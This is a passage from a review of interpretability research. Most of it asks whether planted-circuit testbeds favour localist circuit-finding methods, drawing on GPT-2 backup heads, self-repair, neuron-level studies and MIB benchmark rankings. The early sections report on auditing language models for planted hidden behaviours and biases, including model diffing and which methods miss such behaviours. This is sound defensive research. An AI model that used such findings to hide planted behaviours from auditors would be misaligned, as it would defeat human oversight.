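This pattern does not always hold. Wang and colleagues also planted demographic biases in models that answer medical questions. A related tool detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more chat quality (−0.40). Narrow finetuning also did not always leave a readable trace. Without any mixing, the activation differences of the medical models contained almost no words related to the planted bias. Mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, so Wang and colleagues advise against doing it by default.

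### How concentrated a planted change is

None of these scores tests whether a method has correctly located a behaviour, but the weights give some evidence of where it is. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original weights from the finetuned ones, splits each matrix of differences into rank-one pieces, and keeps only the largest. This exposed the planted behaviours much better than earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models, but was hardly better than the baseline on the conversation-trained ones.

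A behaviour that survives this treatment is concentrated in a few directions, but not necessarily in a few neurons or components, because each direction can involve every coordinate and many layers can each contribute a piece. Some of the concentration also comes from how the behaviours were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a low-rank update for each AuditBench behaviour, and such an update can contain at most 64 of these pieces per matrix. But the conversation-trained models had the same limit, so it can't alone explain why the first piece was so informative in the document-trained models.

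Comparing weights or activations in this way requires the original model. Szablewski and colleagues found that tools generally did worse without it, and point out that many frontier models have no natural version to compare with. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by training 3 to 25 per cent of a model's parameters to produce it. Models that already have the behaviour tend to learn it in fewer steps. This difference separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, and the paper also applies the test to hidden behaviours that nobody planted. The auditor has to guess the behaviour first, and fast learning does not show which parameters were already responsible for the behaviour.

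## How distributed computation is in ordinary trained networks

Tracr and, to a large extent, strict interchange intervention training assign each step of a program to one component, with no spare copies. Their networks are poor stand-ins for learned ones only if ordinary training spreads computation more widely. There is good evidence that it does at the level of attention heads, but several recent studies suggest that it does not at the level of single neurons.

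### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers call the name-completion task from earlier sections indirect object identification. A model reads "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" and should continue with "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced GPT-2 Small's answer to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Early heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, and heads in the middle layers use this to make later heads attend less to "Tom". Three late heads, the name movers, then copy "Anna" to the output.

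When Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which normally contribute little, started copying the name instead. Mueller calls this pattern preemption.

The backup heads are evidence against three of the four localist assumptions. Several components can do the same operation, removing the important ones has little visible effect, and more than one small circuit can produce the behaviour. The backup heads are not evidence for or against the fourth assumption, that each neuron carries one variable.

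### Self-repair without spare copies

GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and might therefore lead it to develop backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. When the researchers ablated one attention layer while the model was recalling a fact, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

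Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in models from several families while running them on ordinary text. Self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the missing head, was widespread but incomplete. It varied greatly between prompts, and on some prompts the later parts added back more than the head had contributed.

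Some of this repair happens because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before producing its output. Suppose one head contributes 6 to the right answer, everything else contributes 4, and the divisor is 2, so the answer scores 5. If the divisor stayed the same, removing the head would reduce the score to 2. But removing the head also shrinks the residual stream, and if the divisor falls to 1.6, the score is 2.5. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect could restore up to about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution.

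*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) described another mechanism of self-repair. One head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of a word that has already appeared in the text if earlier layers favour it. Removing the name movers leaves this head with less to suppress. This mechanism accounted for 39 per cent of self-repair on the name task.

Neither mechanism requires duplicate components, so ablating a single part can understate its importance even in a network with no redundancy. The assumption that removing a part reveals its importance is therefore less secure than the assumption that each operation is carried out in one place.

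### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Ordinary training can also produce networks that many explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues tested every subset of neurons and connections in their small network, which computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons, or about 45,500 in total across all the circuits. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 mappings onto the network that passed every interchange test.

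As the two hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

These numbers are evidence against the assumption that there is one small circuit to find, but they overstate how distributed the networks are. If a circuit still works after gaining a connection that hardly matters, both versions are counted. The number of readings also multiplies across neurons, so if three neurons in a circuit each fit eight gates, that circuit alone has 512 readings. The count can therefore be high even when every neuron does something simple.

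Language models might have fewer explanations per behaviour because they have to do many things at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions in parallel, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to four, and then did not change significantly. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which had only three neurons each.

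In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) review cases where probes, SAEs and causal analyses produced plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Claims that networks are neatly organized should be tested in the same way.

### Neurons with one main job

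The case for tidy networks has grown quickly since 2025 and is mostly about neurons in MLP layers. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had started an OpenAI project in 2023 that could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

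Cammarata's new estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

Although 90 per cent of poles are clean, both poles would be clean in only 81 per cent of neurons if a neuron's two poles were independent. Even in those neurons, the two poles could have different functions. Both points matter for methods that treat a neuron as a single variable.

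According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and expanded to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had packed two unrelated features together to save space.

Cammarata also re-examined InceptionV1, the image model that gave the field much of its early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after architectural improvements that left the model size and training data unchanged. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, instead of arbitrary mixtures. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks,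 by contrast, unrelated features overlapped when there were too few dimensions.

Representations may be more distributed in older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) in AlexNet, an early image model. The principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations because AlexNet's representations were distributed over neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that architecture caused much of the difficulty.

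Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score. The share of clean poles depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria for a unit with a single meaning, and a unit can meet one but fail another. The criteria include firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing one causal role.

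### Testing whether descriptions of neurons work

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of this experimentally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network undid 73 per cent of the ablation damage that the best possible simulation could have undone.

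Most neurons had either one causal role or one that far outweighed the others. This supports the assumption that each neuron carries one variable, but the descriptions worked best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still make the same contribution each time. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

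Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for practical tasks. The neurons they chose steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Comparing neurons before and after finetuning also helped an auditor find planted behaviours, so neuron-level methods can work on testbeds with planted behaviours too.

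### Facts spread over readable neurons

The first of these studies also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to that fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

Each neuron can have a clear meaning even when removing any one of them doesn't change the network's answer. Suppose 20 neurons each represent something about Texas, and each adds 0.5 to the score of "Austin" as the state's capital. If "Austin" leads the second-highest answer by 6, removing any one neuron reduces the lead to 5.5, and removing 11 still leaves "Austin" ahead by 0.5.

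A researcher could understand this network fairly well by reading the neurons' descriptions. But if they ablated the neurons one at a time and checked only the answer, they would conclude that no neuron matters. If they measured the score instead, they would find that each neuron has a small effect, like the two added halves of *v* in the opening section.

A network with clean neurons can also have redundant heads. Even if GPT-2's backup heads all read from perfectly clean neurons, ablating a name mover would still have little effect. The new findings on neurons therefore support only the narrowest of the four localist assumptions.

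### How many neurons a behaviour needs

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely subject-verb agreement is spread in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose, for example, "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". Arora and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations.

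About 200 of a model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of its preference for the right verb. This circuit was as small as those made from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output rather than the neurons inside the layer. Circuits made from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinear function that MLP layers apply to each neuron.

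Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the 200 neurons and keeping the rest. This had nearly the same effect as replacing every MLP neuron with its average, so the MLP layers don't seem to have many backup neurons for this task. But the attention heads kept running in both experiments, so the result doesn't show whether heads duplicate each other's computations.

A second task was to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires two steps of reasoning. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions of this type, changing the activation of one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

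So single interventions sometimes have large effects in an ordinary language model. But Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Such a circuit can still be a tiny fraction of the model.

This distinction matters more as models get larger. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Tigges and colleagues' sparsity test on 23 open models. The test kept the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero, allowing the loss to rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number it had to keep rose about 20-fold. That number also rose in the other three dense families (those without experts).

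| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The original 92.2 per cent figure also left out a block of neurons that the Qwen model uses for every token. With that block included, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

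These counts cover everything a model does on a token, whereas Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons cover one grammatical choice. A larger model may use more neurons because it does more things, without spreading each thing across more neurons. So the reply shows that the whole computation is large but doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one job. inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately.

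### A forecasting model with no sign of superposition

Superposition may also depend on what a network has to learn. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for it in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use and traffic. A one-layer version performed about as well as deeper ones on eight standard benchmarks. Yıldırım trained SAEs on its MLP neurons, using dictionaries with half to four times as many latents as neurons. If the neurons contained many overlapping features, a larger dictionary should separate them and preserve the forecasts better.

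When SAE reconstructions replaced the real activations, forecasting error differed by an average of only 0.214 per cent between the smallest and largest dictionaries. When Yıldırım then multiplied each of the ten most active latents by five, the forecasts changed by about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

The third test gave a less clear result. In a layer without superposition, most of the extra latents should stay unused. More than 60 per cent were unused in some of the traffic models, but nearly all were active on most benchmarks. Yıldırım argues that these active latents help reconstruct activations without affecting the forecasts.

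The result is good evidence that a transformer can forecast well on these benchmarks without much superposition, which is all Yıldırım claims. It is weak evidence about language models, since simple linear models also do well on them. It also doesn't show that the forecasting model's computation is localized. If changing any one latent hardly affects the forecast, the computation may be spread over many latents, so this model may be evidence against the assumption that single interventions have visible effects.

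### Training language models to have small circuits

Changing how a learned network is trained can also make its computation localized. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections per neuron makes it hard for a network to spread a concept across many neurons.

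Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well with all other nodes fixed at their average activations. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with similar overall performance.

The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another encodes the type of mark as a single variable, positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

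A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models use a related mechanism, although different mechanisms can fail in the same way.

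These models come closest to satisfying all four localist assumptions while learning their own algorithms. But they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Part of the extra computation is due to hardware and training methods that suit dense matrices. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce it, but they doubt that such networks will ever be as efficient as dense ones. If they are right, efficiency is a practical reason for ordinary training to spread computation out.

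Even under strong pressure towards sparsity, some concepts in more complex tasks remained spread across several nodes that also had other functions. In a few cases, Gao and colleagues merged apparently redundant parts by hand to get a simpler circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models.

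*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that makes activations sparse instead of weights, and takes less compute to train than weight-sparse models. Before each MLP, the model must rewrite its activations as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary. Mack and colleagues estimate that a model of this kind with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an equally capable dense one.

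Most directions in this dictionary have entries of equal size in every coordinate, differing only in sign. Researchers therefore learn almost nothing from a single coordinate, as in SynthSAEBench, but here the network can pass on only features from the dictionary, and every direction in the dictionary is known. By design, such a network violates the assumption that each coordinate holds one variable, while giving direction-finding methods an exact list of directions to recover.

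## The same methods scored on a planted circuit and on ordinary language models

The MIB benchmark comes closest to a direct test of whether planted circuits favour localist methods, because Mueller and colleagues ran the same circuit-finding methods on a planted circuit and on four language models. They made the planted model with strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), the procedure used to build InterpBench. The planted model has six layers with four attention heads each and follows a simplified version of GPT-2's name-completion circuit. The language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. All five models perform the name-completion task, so one can compare the methods' rankings across models.

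### Scoring a circuit without an answer key

On the planted model, Mueller and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, since they knew the true edges. On the language models, they used each method to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's edges, and measured the faithfulness *f*(*k*) of the circuit containing a share *k* of the edges. They then calculated two scores, the circuit-model distance (CMD) and the circuit performance ratio (CPR):

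CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

Both integrals run from *k* = 0 to *k* = 1. A CMD of 0 is best and means that circuits of every size behave like the full model. A high CPR means that the circuits strongly favour the right answer, even if they favour it more strongly than the full model does.

Random circuits scored a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2 because their faithfulness stays near 0 until they contain about half the edges, then climbs to 1. The first half of the edges contributes 0.5 to CMD and the second half about 0.25.

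### The methods

Some of the methods are versions of edge attribution patching (EAP). Ordinary EAP takes an edge's replacement value from another prompt, but two versions use a constant instead, either the average activation or a vector trained to disrupt the model as little as possible. Two others average the gradient over several points. EAP-IG-inputs gets these points by blending the two prompts' embeddings and running the network from there, while EAP-IG-activations blends the activations at each layer separately.

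Exact edge patching changes one edge at a time and reruns the model to measure the effect of each replacement, which EAP only estimates. This took too long on the larger models.

Node attribution patching uses the same gradient estimate as EAP but scores single coordinates of a component's output. Adding a coordinate to the circuit counts as adding a small fraction of every edge that leaves the component.

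Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a probability for each edge. During training, it simultaneously leaves some edges intact, replaces others and partly replaces the rest. Its loss has the same two parts as subnetwork probing's.

Information flow routes make no replacements. They compare what a component writes, *a*ᵤ, with what a later component reads, *a*ᵥ:

importance = max(‖*a*ᵥ‖ − ‖*a*ᵤ − *a*ᵥ‖, 0)

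Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose a component reads (3, 1), made up of (3, 0) from one source and (0, 1) from another. The first source scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the second scores 4 − 3 = 1, so they get three-quarters and one-quarter of the importance.

| Method | Planted model (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD, lower is better) |
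|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, trained replacement | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
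| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

### How well the rankings agree

Exact edge patching was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted model, where it did worse than random scores. Information flow routes did better than only random scores on GPT-2 but tied with EAP-IG-inputs on the planted model. EAP-IG-activations did well on both.

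Across all eleven rows, Spearman's rank correlation between scores on the planted model and on GPT-2 is only 0.12. It is almost the same, 0.13, when CPR replaces CMD as the GPT-2 score. Leaving out exact edge patching, however, raises the correlation to 0.50.

Scores on Qwen-2.5 agree much better with those on the planted model. For Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, only eight rows have scores, because exact edge patching, UGS and EAP with a trained replacement needed too much compute to run. The last column below therefore uses the same eight rows for every model.

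| Language model | Agreement with the planted model, all 11 rows | Without exact edge patching | Eight rows available for every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 | – | – | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1 | – | – | 0.64 |

On those eight rows, results for the four language models correlate far more closely with one another (0.93 to 0.98) than with results for the planted model, although the planted model's ranking is still related to theirs.

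The different metrics may explain some or all of this gap. AUROC measures how highly a method ranks the true edges, while CMD measures how well the chosen edges reproduce the model's behaviour. A CMD score for the planted model would help show how much of the gap comes from the metrics, but MIB's tables don't include one. There is also only one planted model, so the ranking of methods on it may not be typical of SIIT models. Small differences between methods may also mean little, since random scores had an AUROC of 0.44 when about 0.5 is expected.

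### Whether localist methods gain on the planted model

The table shows no tendency for the methods that depend most on localist assumptions to rank higher on the planted circuit than on the language models. We would expect that tendency if the planted circuit favoured localist methods.

Exact edge patching depends most directly on single replacements having visible effects, which SIIT encourages. It should therefore have had an advantage on the planted model, but it ranked last there after ranking first on GPT-2. UGS varies many edges at once, so it should have done worse on the planted model, but it did well on both. Node attribution patching, which treats each coordinate as a unit, ranked near the bottom on both. This is consistent with SIIT's training, which lets a component mix its variables freely.

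EAP with an average replacement rose from seventh on GPT-2 to second on the planted model, and EAP with a trained replacement rose from eighth to third. Both make the same assumptions about localization as ordinary EAP, so localization can't explain why they gained and ordinary EAP didn't. Mueller and colleagues offer a better explanation for the rankings on language models. They tested every circuit by replacing the excluded edges with values from another prompt, which gave an advantage to methods that had used the same kind of replacement to find their circuits. Those methods have no such advantage on the planted model, where circuits are scored against an answer key.

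The result for exact edge patching is puzzling because EAP, which estimates the same effects, scored 0.73 on the planted model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact edge patching did worse because it used fewer examples. They also point out that it scores each edge in isolation, but so does EAP. Another possibility is that it found the right edges but ranked them in the wrong direction. Its AUROC of 0.28 means that it ranked true edges below false ones 72 per cent of the time, so reversing the ranking would give 0.72. This could happen if replacing many of the true edges had effects of the opposite sign to those ranked highest. Exact edge patching also did poorly on Qwen-2.5, which suggests that its problems are not specific to planted circuits.

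Every method in this comparison scores edges, components or coordinates. MIB did not run direction-finding methods, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), on the planted model, so even a clearer result couldn't show whether a planted circuit would favour EAP over them.

### The metric's own preference for localization

CMD rewards methods that reproduce a model's behaviour with few edges. If every edge contributed equally to the answer and the contributions added up, a circuit with a share *k* of the edges would have a faithfulness of *k* no matter which edges it contained. Every method would then have a CMD of 0.5. If 1 per cent of the edges produced the whole answer, a perfect method would have a CMD close to 0. CMD can therefore separate good methods from bad ones only where the computation is at least partly concentrated. It would not reward a method for correctly reporting that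 a computation involved every edge.

But CMD only weakly favours very small circuits. Half the score comes from circuits with more than half the edges, and a method that needs 1 per cent of the edges instead of 0.1 per cent loses less than 0.01. Two papers from autumn 2026 criticise this weighting and propose scores that use a logarithmic scale for circuit size. These scores reward compact circuits better, so they also favour localized explanations more strongly than CMD does.

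### Later results on the leaderboard

A 2025 workshop used MIB's public leaderboard for a competition. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The results table gives no planted-model score for any of the new methods, so the comparison above can't include them.

Two of the successful entries made existing scores more stable. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and from Edge Pruning. This gave the highest CPR on GPT-2, 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that 9.1 per cent of GPT-2's edges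 switched between helping and harming the name task when the sample of prompts changed. Its method filters out such edges and had some of the best CMD scores. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric.

The 2026 results show this even more clearly. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns one ranking of components for circuits of every size. At each training step, it picks a size at random, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked components, replaces the rest with their values from another prompt, and adjusts the ranking to favour the right answer. As of September 2026, it led the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

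A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model did. Circuits can exceed the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer. Suppose a method's faithfulness rises steadily from 0 to 3 as circuits grow to half the model, then falls steadily to 1 as they grow to the full model. Its CPR is 1.75, which beats the score of 1 for a method whose circuits always match the model, but its CMD is about 0.92, compared with 0 for the other method.

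*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared Matryoshka attribution's published circuits with those from its own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, using circuits made of whole components. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Summed over the twelve combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution, which gives average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92.

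JuntaLearner also tests the assumption that removing components one at a time reveals which ones matter. It learns which sets of components have the largest effect when removed together, and it can hold later components at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used ordinary patching on GPT-2, the backup name mover heads looked more important than the main ones, with an effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the main heads. When they held later components fixed, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

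Yet exact patching of one head at a time did almost as well as JuntaLearner overall, averaging 0.64 against 0.65 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both on five tasks in each of three language models. They scored the effect of removing the chosen heads, with extra weight on small circuits, and used one JuntaLearner setting per model. Single-head patching fell to 0.56 when they ranked heads by the size of their effects and ignored the sign. So self-repair can badly distort the ranking for one task, but single removals still work fairly well on ordinary models if the ranking takes the sign into account.

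### Locating a variable inside a layer

MIB's other track covers the direction-finding methods that the circuit track leaves out. Mueller and colleagues start with a proposed algorithm and ask where a language model stores one of the algorithm's variables. A method supplies a featurizer, which is a reversible map from a hidden vector to new coordinates, and identifies which of them hold the variable. Interchange interventions then test whether they do.

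For two-digit addition, the variable might be whether to carry a one. The base prompt could be 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source prompt 30 + 47, which does not. If the chosen coordinates encode this variable, replacing their values with those from the source prompt should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS, which learns the directions it swaps, with three methods that learn only which features to swap from a fixed set. The features were the vector's ordinary coordinates, its principal components or the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They also tried swapping the whole vector. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers.

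| Variable | DAS | Ordinary coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple multiple choice | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| A city's continent | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| A city's country | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| The carry in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS was usually best on average, and SAE features were no better than ordinary coordinates. DAS's lead shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when Mueller and colleagues counted only each method's best layer. On the science questions in Gemma-2, for example, DAS scored 94 per cent at its best layer for the final answer, while ordinary coordinates scored 99 per cent at theirs.

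The good results for ordinary coordinates don't show that each coordinate holds one variable, because the method can swap any number of coordinates at once, and a large enough group may contain most of a variable that is spread across them. DAS doesn't always find something compact either. For the final answer to multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues let it use half the dimensions of the residual stream.

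DAS also had an advantage because it learned its features from the same kind of swap used to score it. The SAEs had learned theirs without information about the variables. SAEs also reconstruct vectors imperfectly, and Mueller and colleagues kept the base prompt's reconstruction error during each swap. If that error contained part of the variable, it would have biased the model towards its original answer.

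For the name task, Mueller and colleagues looked at four GPT-2 attention heads that carry two signals about the repeated name, its position and its identity. A search over whole heads separated the signals fairly well, assigning position to three heads and identity to the fourth. DAS, which works with directions inside the heads, separated them better. Its mean squared error was 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. These results suggest that assuming each component does one job was a useful approximation here, but that some of each signal was in heads assigned to the other.

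Nobody knows for certain which variables these language models compute, so a low score could mean that the method failed or that the variable doesn't exist. For example, DAS seemed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1 when the two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they needed a carry. But on those prompts the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer, and the apparent success disappeared on random pairs. Mueller and colleagues think the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear methods cannot find.

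### Maps that can fit anything

In the 2025 competition, the only team to enter this track extended DAS with non-linear functions. Accuracy in Llama-3.1 rose from 75 to 83 per cent for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 per cent for its country. A simpler version, with one fixed non-linear function instead of an added neural network, did about as well. Arad and colleagues say the added network operated only during training. The gains may therefore come from an easier search for good directions, and they don't establish that Llama-3.1 stores these variables non-linearly.

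Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible featurizer may create a variable that the model doesn't use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm that solves a task will match any network that solves it.

Their proof mainly requires that every input produce a different hidden state and that every possible output be reachable from some hidden state. The first requirement lets a map work like a lookup table, which identifies the input from the hidden state and assigns the value the algorithm's variable would have. The second lets the map turn any combination of swapped values into a hidden state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The interchange test then succeeds even if the network never computed the variable. The proof also assumes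 that there are at most countably many inputs and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models on the name task, using an algorithm whose one internal variable is the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps, which DAS uses, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

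This is a serious objection to using interchange accuracy alone to choose between methods. A more flexible method can score higher because it fits the test better, and MIB's language models have no known mechanism to check the result against. However, the existence proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs, although Sutter and colleagues' maps for Pythia did work on held-out test prompts.

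The objection also makes it harder to replace localist methods with more general ones. Assuming that variables correspond to single neurons is too strict for many networks, but allowing any map makes the test meaningless. DAS lies between these extremes because it allows only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough to match the algorithm in the largest Pythia model they tested. The complexity of the map needed therefore gives some information about what a network has learned, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

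## What the testbeds share, and how to build ones closer to learned networks

No testbed has all the difficulties of a learned network, and each leaves out different ones.

| Testbed | Who fixed the mechanism | One variable per coordinate | Superposition | Redundancy | Tasks | Can test | Cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6502 chip | Engineers | Yes, one signal per wire | No | Little | 3 games | Lesions, analyses of activity | Methods that need gradients or weights |
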